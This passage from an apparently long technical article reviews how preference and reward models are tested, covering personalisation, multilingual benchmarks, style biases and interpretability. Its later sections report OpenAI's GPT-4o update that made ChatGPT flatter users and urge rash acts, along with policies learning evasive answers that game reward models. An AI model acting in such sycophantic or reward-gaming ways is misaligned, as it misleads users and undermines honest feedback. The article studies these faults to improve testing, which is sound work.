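| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral RM 7B, further trained on such cases | 98.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and people agreed with its labels on at least 95 percent of a sample of 100. The last model had trained on cases made the same way, which helps explain its near-perfect scores. It scored 78.7 percent on another team's data, compared with 67.9 percent for the original Mistral model.

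Accuracy on single contexts can overstate how often a model correctly reverses its ranking between two users with opposite preferences. A model with 75 percent accuracy may be right for both users in anywhere from 50 to 75 percent of cases, depending on how often it is wrong for both. Developers should also report the share of cases in which the model is right for both users.

Pitis and colleagues also gave models unmistakable instructions to rate bad responses higher, then measured agreement with the original labels. A model that followed them would agree with well under 50 percent of the labels. UltraRM, a preference model with 13 billion parameters, still agreed with 71.9 percent of the labels on Chatbot Arena data, down from 77.1 percent with no instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 39.3 percent.

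### Inferring the context and judging within it

Users rarely spell out their situation, so a model has to work out what a user wants and then judge the responses accordingly. Pitis and colleagues prove that the total error can't exceed the sum of the errors in these two steps:

error in the score gap ≤ |true gap − model's gap in the true context| + |model's gap in the true context − model's gap in the guessed context|

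Suppose a physics student asks why the sky is blue, and the careful answer should score 2.0 above the chatty one. When the preference model's input includes the fact that the user studies physics, it scores the careful answer 1.5 higher, so its error in judging is 0.5. Without that fact, it infers that the user is a small child and scores the careful answer 1.0 lower than the chatty one, for a total error of 3.0. The wrong inference adds 2.5 of that error, and better training on physics answers could remove only the other 0.5.

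A more specific context makes it easier to judge which response is preferred, but is harder to infer. A context as specific as "the preferred response is B" makes judging trivial, but inferring it is as hard as the original problem. A general profile of the user is easier to infer and works for many prompts, but makes judging harder.

To measure both steps, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the test set as five invented users would. They then gave their trained model either a user's true profile or one GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from a few of that user's choices.

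| What the model knew about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

With 32 choices, inference adds only about four points of error. Some of the remaining 20 points may come from the labels rather than from bad judging, because GPT-4 Turbo reproduced only 73.8 percent of its own labels when it scored the responses one at a time. Results from five invented users also can't show how many choices real people would have to make, especially since people often contradict their earlier choices.

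These results are much better than those Yang got when trying to steer preference models with descriptions of demographic groups. One likely reason is that the criteria and situations indicate what the user needs, while a user's sex or region is little help in predicting which essay on pineapple they would like.

### Personalized RewardBench

The benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question has a rubric of about five points that the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response using the rubric and the rejected response under instructions to avoid it.

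Five annotators divided up the responses and rated each from 1 to 5. For meeting the rubric, the chosen responses averaged at least 4.84 in every subject and the rejected ones at most 1.49. The chosen responses also rated somewhat higher for general helpfulness, with averages of 4.89 to 4.97 against 4.30 to 4.55. The paper concludes that the responses differ only in how well they suit the user, but the difference in helpfulness means that a model could often pick the right response without knowing anything about the user.

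The main results measure how accurate the models are without access to the users' histories. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72 to 76 percent accuracy depending on the subject. GPT-5.1 scored 65 to 71 percent, and InternLM2 7B, the best scalar model, scored 66 to 75 percent. Adding the raw history made standard models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model trained by the researchers first turned the history into a likely rubric.

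Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8 and 99.1 percent when given the true rubric. Inferring what the user wants therefore seems much harder than judging the responses, although Gemini had the advantage of having written them. Adding a second user with opposite wishes to each question would make this a better test of personalisation, because no model could then beat 50 percent by picking the generally better response.

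The paper also reports that accuracy on the benchmark predicts downstream performance. The researchers used six scalar preference models from two families to steer a policy with only half a billion parameters, and another language model graded the results against each user's rubric. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two rival tests of personalisation. However, with six models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

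The result depends largely on one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which was the least accurate of the six on the benchmark but produced the second-best outcomes in both settings. Without it, the published rankings give correlations of 0.70 and 0.90. The benchmark may be a good predictor, but six models are too few to establish that. The PPO runs also had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and two of the six policies ended up worse than they started.

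### Models that follow written principles

Some newer preference models let users or developers state what to reward instead of leaving the model to infer it. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that reads a principle, such as avoiding jargon, along with a prompt and several responses, then reasons about the responses before scoring and ranking them. The same model could reward brevity for a customer-service team and detail for a research team.

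Yu and colleagues' test, RABench, uses 50 of the 200 principles they wrote. Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow the principle, and four others judged the answers. The researchers kept the longest ranking in which at least three of the four judges supported every pairwise order. Two people checked each ranking, and 1,002 rankings remained. The researchers report that existing preference models adapt poorly to these principles and that their own model does much better. Because this procedure drops comparisons on which the judges disagree, the test probably leaves out the cases where the principles are hardest to apply.

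Nvidia's method is narrower, checking whether a response satisfies a principle, yes or no. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract principles, such as clarity or accuracy, from the written feedback of more than 7,000 annotators. They kept a principle only if all the annotators who had commented on the response raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction in 88.9 percent of cases.

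For testing, the same team built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs where three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a principle and the other didn't. The principles concern faults such as repetition, missing information or answering in the wrong language. Hardly anyone wants those faults, so a model could do well by favouring the better response and ignoring the principle. RABench has a similar weakness, because each principle comes with its own set of responses. Both benchmarks would test tunability better if the model had to rank the same responses under opposing principles, such as "be brief" and "explain every step".

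### New languages

To test whether a preference model works in other languages, researchers translate a test and check whether the model still makes the right choices. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated about 2,900 RewardBench comparisons into 23 languages with Google Translate, then had people check the translations and removed comparisons that didn't translate well. Language models acting as judges lost 3 percent of their accuracy on average, while scalar preference models and DPO-trained models used as preference models both lost more than 8 percent. One scalar model, URM Llama 3.1 8B, scored 79.8 percent in Spanish but 64.0 percent in Hebrew.

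A model can have the same average accuracy in two languages but make different choices in each. If it is 80 percent accurate in both English and Indonesian, its choices could differ on up to 40 percent of the pairs, because its mistakes may fall on different pairs in each language. Gureja and colleagues therefore measured how often each model made the same choice in English and in translation. No model was fully consistent, and Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but less consistent. Models also did better on better translations, so some of the loss in performance outside English comes from the quality of the test's translations.

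The gap has since narrowed. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on data in 72 languages. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, scored 89.2 percent on M-RewardBench and 90.8 percent on the English original. A comparable model trained only on English data scored 88.1 and 91.0 percent, so the base model apparently already had most of the ability to judge other languages.

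The researchers also used DPO to train one policy with their mR3 judge and another with Nvidia's multilingual judge, which was slightly less accurate on M-RewardBench and about ten points less accurate on another multilingual test. Across 23 languages, the policy trained with Nvidia's judge won 47.0 percent of chat comparisons against GPT-4.1 mini, and the mR3 policy won 45.2 percent. The mR3 policy did better on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

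Translated benchmarks provide little evidence about the least-served languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which extends the approach to judges that also read images, notes that none of M-RewardBench's languages counts as low-resource, and adds Bengali and Kazakh. *Relic* (2025) observes that nearly all open preference models learn from data in high-resource languages. Translated benchmarks also test only whether a model understands a language. A Turkish version of an American question about etiquette can't show what Turkish users consider polite, and on such questions it may be right for the ranking to change with the language.

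A preference model can be equally accurate in every language and still give the same response a higher score in some languages than in others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four scalar preference models and four judges the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Responses in languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. This doesn't affect accuracy, which compares responses within one language, but it matters when a developer accepts every response above a fixed score. On safety questions, one scalar model was 93 percent accurate in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian, yet a single threshold let through 23 percent of English responses and 67 percent of Ukrainian ones.

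This variation is predictable for scalar models, because their scores are comparable only within one prompt, and a translated prompt is a different prompt. This explanation doesn't apply to the judges, whose ratings varied by up to half a point even though they used a fixed scale from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues found that subtracting a separate constant for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61 percent on average. They also warn that a policy could earn more reward by switching languages, but their experiment can't confirm this, because the prompt and the response always changed language together.

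### New subjects and new sources

To test transfer to a new subject, a developer can train two preference models on the same number of comparisons, only one of them with comparisons about medicine, and evaluate both on the same medical test. The highest achievable accuracy is the same for both models, so the difference between their scores shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving medicine out of the training data.

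Published tests rarely change only one thing at a time. *Personalized RewardBench* trained five kinds of personalised preference model on Chatbot Arena data and tested them on its own questions. When built on Llama 3.1 8B and used without user profiles, four scored between 58 and 68 percent, and the fifth did no better than guessing. Several off-the-shelf models did better. But the low scores can't be attributed to new subjects alone, because the users, the questions and the source of the responses all changed at once. The researchers also had to adapt the methods because the benchmark has only one question per user.

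Anugraha and colleagues tested their judges on toxic-language data not used in training. Training raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 78 to 90 for the judge built on Qwen3 14B. The score of a judge built on the older Qwen2.5 fell from 91 to 90. Good performance on unfamiliar data can therefore come from the base model, so developers should test the base model before and after training.

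Preference models can also become less accurate when responses come from a new source. Razin and colleagues' model, which was trained on UltraFeedback, lost accuracy when it judged the policy's own responses. Developers can check for this cheaply by collecting labels on a few hundred pairs of their policy's responses.

### Limits on personalisation

The main objection to tuning a preference model to each user is that some users want things it shouldn't reward. Chatbot Arena voters, for example, favoured the more agreeable response when a user made an invalid moral claim. A personalised model that learned from such votes would predict them more accurately but would teach the policy to flatter. Similarly, someone who wants to get into a partner's phone would prefer instructions to a refusal.

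*Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) proposes limits on how far users can personalise a model. The law sets restrictions that nobody can waive, the company providing the model may add its own, and users can tailor whatever remains. Each company must still decide where its own limits lie, for example whether a user may ask for answers from one side of a political dispute.

Once a developer has written down its limits, it can test them the same way it tests tunability. The table shows the results a bounded model should produce.

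| Two responses | What the test changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and chatty answers about the sky | The user asks for a simple explanation | The chatty answer moves ahead |
| The same two answers | A translator puts everything into Turkish | The ranking stays the same |
| A correction and an endorsement of a false claim about vaccines | The user believes the claim | The correction stays ahead |
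| A refusal and instructions for getting into a partner's phone | The user likes direct, practical answers | The refusal stays ahead |

The test should include pairs where the user's taste favours the response that crosses a safety limit. Suppose a model scores a formal refusal 1.0 above a chatty harmful answer, and a user's liking for chatty answers adds 1.5 to the harmful answer's score. The harmful answer then scores 0.5 higher than the refusal, although the model never learned to favour harm. A test where both responses have the same tone would miss this.

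A model that passes 300 independent cases without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1 percent. Users can also rewrite their profiles until one gets past the limits, so developers should search for such profiles as well as test ordinary ones.

A developer could instead block unacceptable responses first and personalise only among the rest. This keeps a user's preferences from changing what counts as acceptable, but the filter needs its own tests in every language. With a single cut-off like the one Zhou and colleagues used, the filter may block a harmful answer in English but let it through in Ukrainian.

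## Testing which features of a response earn a high score

A preference model can learn to favour long, chatty or flattering answers even if its developers didn't intend it to. Developers can check for this by changing one feature of a response and seeing whether its score changes. They can also look inside the model to see how it computes the score.

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

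*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters comparisons from RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking intact. Some changes follow a template, such as putting quotation marks around the prompt and both responses. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. The rest target code, maths or safety questions. The researchers tested seven scalar models and three language models acting as judges, all of which did well on RewardBench. Both kinds lost accuracy, sometimes falling below 50 percent.

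The test compares rankings because a change to a response can legitimately affect its score. A response wrapped in stray quotation marks may deserve a slightly lower score, but if both responses are wrapped in them, the better one should still rank higher.

One of the changes exposed a flaw in RewardBench's maths questions. Every correct response puts the final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a model could pick the right response by its format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

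Developers should also report how many rankings flipped, because accuracy can hide some of the flips, as it can in translated tests.

The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original text lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. But some of the changes are adversarial, such as one that adds the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a faulty one. The programs still run as before, but a rater might reasonably dislike misleading comments. A language model wrote the paraphrases used in other changes, and it may occasionally have changed the meaning.

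Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust model. They used responses that people had rated, had a language model paraphrase each one, and minimised

(score − rating)² + α × (score − paraphrase's score)²

The second term penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, and α, set to 10, controls the size of the penalty. The table shows accuracy in each area before and after the changes, averaged over all the changes that apply to that area.

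| Area | Standard model, original text | Standard model, altered text | Robust model, original text | Robust model, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model was more accurate on the original text in all four areas, but the robust model was more accurate on altered text in three of them. The robust model was also less affected by changes other than paraphrasing. Each model was then used to pick the best of 64 responses, either as the final output or as data for fine-tuning. Another language model judged the results and preferred the robust model's in up to 59 percent of comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to compare training methods for preference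 models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

### Why a correlation with length doesn't prove bias

Suppose two preference models score three answers about the benefits of exercise. One model gives a point for each relevant fact, and the other gives a point for every 50 words. The last row shows the shortest answer padded with empty sentences.

| Answer | Words | Relevant facts | Score from the fact-counting model | Score from the word-counting model |
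|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long | 150 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Short, padded | 150 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

On the first three answers, length and score correlate perfectly for both models, although one of them ignores length. Only the padded answer distinguishes the two models. Conversely, if longer answers in a test set also contain more errors, a model that rewards length and punishes errors could show no correlation between length and score.

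### Adding length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of controlled change to test five features of responses. A language model rewrote each response to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original response, so any quirks of the rewriting should affect both.

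The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They tested four scalar models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The models scored the version with lists higher in 89.5 percent of pairs and the wordier version higher in 60.1 percent. The scalar models disagreed with the majority of raters more than half the time in both the jargon and the vagueness pairs. People chose the flattering version in about 50 percent of pairs, and the scalar models chose it about as often, but the judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 percent.

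Models and raters disagreed on 39.4 percent of pairs overall. This figure, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call miscalibration, measures how often models disagree with the majority vote of three raters, not whether their predicted probabilities are right. Some disagreement is inevitable, because two of the three raters will sometimes share a view that most people reject. Comparing how often people and models choose the altered version is less sensitive to this problem.

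The researchers also looked for the source of these tendencies in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one response used lists, it was the chosen response 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, it was only 54.4 percent, so a slight imbalance in the data may have turned into a strong tendency in the models. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at 0.36 with a scalar model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

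To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with raters fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, mostly because the models improved on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery and from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists. The models hadn't been choosing those two features more often than people did, so the extra training overcorrected them. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed both the improvements and the increases in disagreement.

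All the test prompts were single questions in English. The vagueness test also used research questions about language technology, where people want specific answers, so its results may not carry over to casual conversation.

### Changing the substance but not the style

Stability alone isn't enough, so developers also need to check that scores change when the substance does.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write most of the correct and incorrect responses, so that a preference model couldn't tell them apart by recognising a stronger model's writing. In one example, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowered one preference model's score only from 4.48 to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

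Each of the benchmark's 1,327 test cases has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The researchers compare every correct version with every incorrect one and group the nine results by which response has the richer style.

| Model | Correct response is richer | Same style | Incorrect response is richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
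| Nemotron-4 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM (Qwen2 7B) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A model that responded only to substance would have the same accuracy in all three columns, while one that responded only to rich style would score 100, 50 and 0 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that many existing models are closer to models of style preference. That seems too harsh for Skywork-Reward, which prefers the correct response in about three quarters of cases when the styles match. But style often outweighs the error, especially in maths and code, where its accuracy falls to 28.4 and 30.7 percent when the incorrect response has the richer style. SOLAR instead favours plain responses.

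The researchers also report that RM-Bench predicts downstream performance better than RewardBench does, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.21. They used only four preference models, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

A developer can also keep the responses and change the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, paired similar prompts that need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Each answer is fluent and accurate, but wrong for the other prompt.

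Preference models with 7 billion parameters chose the right answer 53.6 percent of the time, averaged over four kinds of task. The researchers scored 82.8 percent on a sample. The models scored an answer higher with its own prompt than with a similar one 49.4 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence against them because only scores for the same prompt are comparable. The models are also old and small by current standards, though the test is easy to repeat on new ones. Shen and colleagues found that more consistent preference models trained more useful chatbots.

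### Searching for unexpectedly high scores

All these tests look for faults that somebody has already thought of. To find others, developers can search for text that scores far higher than it should, as Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2023. A program starts with some text, replaces small pieces of it, keeps the replacements that raise the score, and repeats. A person then reads the results and judges whether they deserve their scores.

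*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a search on a preference model with 2 billion parameters. Many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical, and emoji were common. Answers that stressed that the question was subjective scored well whether it asked about the best thing ever or the worst.

The evasive answers are probably the more serious finding. RLHF trains the policy only on responses that the policy itself writes, so a string of symbols that the starting policy would write once in a trillion attempts will probably never come up in training, however high its score. But the policy can easily write "it depends" and learn to repeat it. Developers can sort the results by how likely the starting policy is to produce them, and deal with the most likely first.

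This check is most useful before training begins, when a developer can still label the bad responses it finds as rejected, retrain the preference model and search again. One bad result proves that a flaw exists, but a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that there is none, because a different starting text or a longer search might have found one.

### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are very short, a developer can score every possible answer instead of searching for high-scoring ones. Christian and colleagues had ten preference models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Models based on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabularies, and those based on Gemma have about 256,000.

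Two models from the same developer gave very different results. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" highly. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words about violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one.

Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear too often in the unsafe responses that raters rejected. If so, the models may have learned to penalise mentions of a group as well as abuse of it, and a policy could learn to avoid mentioning the group.

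The researchers compared the models with people using 1.8 million votes from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a model and the visitors and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means a model ordered about 65 percent of pairs as the visitors did, and two models ordered about 78 percent the same way. Out of more than 7,000 items, visitors ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it around 320th on average. "Black people" ranked around 203rd for visitors and 6,591st for the models.

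The website's visitors don't represent the general population, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. A gap of more than 6,000 places for the name of a group still calls for a follow-up test, such as scoring full sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are common. After the researchers accounted for that, the effect was still statistically significant in two of the ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, and in eight when it asked for the worst. How common a word is shouldn't affect a preference model's scores, so Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the language model it was built on.

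A model's scores for one-word answers are a poor predictor of how it scores real responses, where context changes what a word means. This kind of audit is most useful for generating hypotheses to test on longer texts.

### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used psychologists' lists of words about agency (a person's own goals), such as "success" and "skills", and communion (relationships), such as "family" and "friends". They had ten leading preference models rank these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for something like the greatest thing ever, and half asked for the worst.

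For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

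Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models from which developers build preference models. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to agency and communion words. The difference appeared in both the pretrained versions and the versions later trained to follow instructions.

They then turned the two language models into a kind of preference model, using the equation behind DPO, which recovers a response's score from how much likelier training has made it. If we imagine that someone produced Llama by training Gemma with RLHF, the change in each token's probability reveals the score it must have had. Very rare tokens spoil this calculation, because their probabilities can differ by a factor of 1,000 without ever affecting what a user sees. The researchers therefore weight each difference by the token's average probability:

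weighted score = (p + q) / 2 × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If a token has a probability of 0.1 under one model and 0.4 under the other, the difference in logarithms is 1.39 and the average probability is 0.25, so its weighted score is 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger difference, 6.91, but a weighted score of almost zero.

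For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score of all the tokens the two models share, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To test whether preference training removes such differences, the researchers trained their own preference models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. They report that the difference reappeared and was "surprisingly durable" as they varied the source and amount of data. This is evidence that a preference model's values don't come only from its raters, and it is stronger than the evidence from Malik and colleagues.

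Any developer can run a version of this test by training two preference models from different base models on the same comparisons. If the two models' scores differ by more than scores from repeated training runs on one base model, the raters can't be the cause. The developer would still need votes from the intended population to find out which model is closer to what people want.

### Scores with named parts

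Some preference models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, report separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, which should make it easier to see why a response did well. Liu and colleagues checked whether Nemotron's correctness score separated right responses from wrong ones regardless of length. It did for safety questions, but in maths and code the scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

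In a 2026 forum post, a researcher examined ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 labelled scores and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. The post covers one model and some small samples, so its results are preliminary.

The researcher first trained simple classifiers to predict, from ArmoRM's internal state, whether each labelled score would be above or below its median. The classifiers were right 74 to 92 percent of the time. High accuracy is unsurprising, because ArmoRM calculates the scores directly from the same internal state. A score labelled "safety" could be easy to predict even if it measured politeness.

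A harder test is whether each labelled score predicts people's choices. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only the readability score passed the post's threshold of 65 percent accuracy. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 scores passed. The researcher then used HelpSteer2's separate ratings to build pairs of responses that differed a lot in one quality and little in the others.

| Labelled score | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on pairs that differ mainly in that quality |
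|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The verbosity score clearly tracks verbosity. Its low accuracy on HH-RLHF may only mean that raters often chose the shorter response, not that the score is mislabeled. The complexity result is based on only 35 pairs.

The other labels seem less reliable. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the scores labelled "engagement" and "safety" predicted the better response slightly more often than the score labelled "helpfulness" did, though with 200 pairs the difference could be due to chance. The helpfulness and correctness scores also had a correlation of 0.94 on HH-RLHF responses, so they measured nearly the same thing. Before relying on a label, a developer should test it on pairs that differ only in the quality it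 names, and check that the unrelated scores do not change.

### Sparse features

Most preference models have no named parts, so researchers have to identify them. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal state as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active for any one text. A researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names it, for example "formal tone".

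In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues that trained such networks on the layers that RLHF had changed most. That work examined policies after RLHF, but the method also suits preference models, because a scalar model's last step is simple. It multiplies each number in the final internal state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the autoencoder works on that final state, the score splits up in the same way:

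score ≈ constant + sum of (activation of each feature × effect of that feature on the score)

Suppose the careful answer about the sky scores 1.0 above the chatty one. A breakdown by feature might attribute 0.6 of that gap to naming a physical mechanism and 0.3 to formal tone, with 0.1 left unexplained. The developer can check this by rewriting the careful answer informally without changing its content. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink to about 0.7. If the gap barely changes, the formal-tone feature is mislabeled or the autoencoder has failed to capture something.

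The formula also shows why a feature that can be read from a preference model's internal state may not affect the score. For example, a developer might be able to tell from that state whether a response uses British or American spelling, because the base model learned to distinguish them. That feature could be active in every response and still have no effect on the score. To show that a feature drives the score, the developer has to change it, in the text or inside the model, and measure how the score changes.

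A feature that raises the score may be legitimate. Lists raised scores more often than any other feature that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, but the raters' preference for lists was about as strong as the models'. Flattery is a harder case. The scalar models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, so a developer who wants to represent those raters has no reason to change the model. But a developer who has stated that the model shouldn't reward agreement for its own sake would have to train against flattery, and accept that the model will then predict the raters' choices less well.

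## From test results to a decision about use

After testing a preference model, a developer has to decide whether to use it, and for what. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which its reward signals gave ChatGPT unwanted habits that the company's usual checks didn't stop.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added newer data, changes to memory and a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had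 been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2.0 above the honest one. With 20 percent of the weight on the thumbs signal, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4. With 40 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. A developer who tested each signal separately would get the same results in both cases.

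Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the update's behaviour:

- Offline tests generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

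OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day. In the post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and it later called the release the wrong decision.

A test like Bharadwaj and colleagues' might have caught the problem before training. OpenAI could have written flattering and plain versions of the same answers and scored them with the combined reward, once with the thumbs signal and once without. It would have been a warning if the flattering versions won much more often with the signal included. The prompts would need to include false beliefs, anger and rash plans, where flattery does the most harm.

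It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no training run that left out only this signal. It also doesn't explain how it turned clicks into rewards. Users haven't rated the new answers a policy writes during training, so a model presumably predicted their clicks, but it may not have been a preference model trained on comparisons. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, which a test of the reward alone could have missed.

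### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was especially common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

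OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without these words. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the responses that mentioned creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets. The company had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

Some responses with creatures also ended up in the data for fine-tuning later models. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

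A list of suspected biases probably wouldn't have helped, because hardly anyone would think to test a reward for goblins. A developer could instead score many responses to each prompt and list the words that appear much more often in the high-scoring ones. If "goblin" were on the list, the developer could then replace it with an ordinary metaphor and score the responses again. This second step matters because responses with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which this reward was supposed to favour, and the comparison OpenAI describes doesn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness. The 76.2 percent figure measures how widespread the tendency was, not how strongly the word affected the score.

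Testing the reward alone could not have shown the habit spreading to other personalities. A developer has to track the policy's wording during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt, to see that. OpenAI says its evidence suggests that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, but it doesn't report a run that left out the Nerdy reward and kept everything else the same. It also doesn't say whether that reward came from a preference model.

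### Choosing between two invented models

A developer can tolerate a chatbot that sometimes mentions goblins, but not one that encourages rash decisions. Each test therefore needs a limit that reflects how much harm the fault could do. Models A and B in this table are invented.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 74% | 71% | None |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group | 56% | 66% | At least 60% |
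| Rankings that flip after a paraphrase | 18% | 7% | At most 10% |

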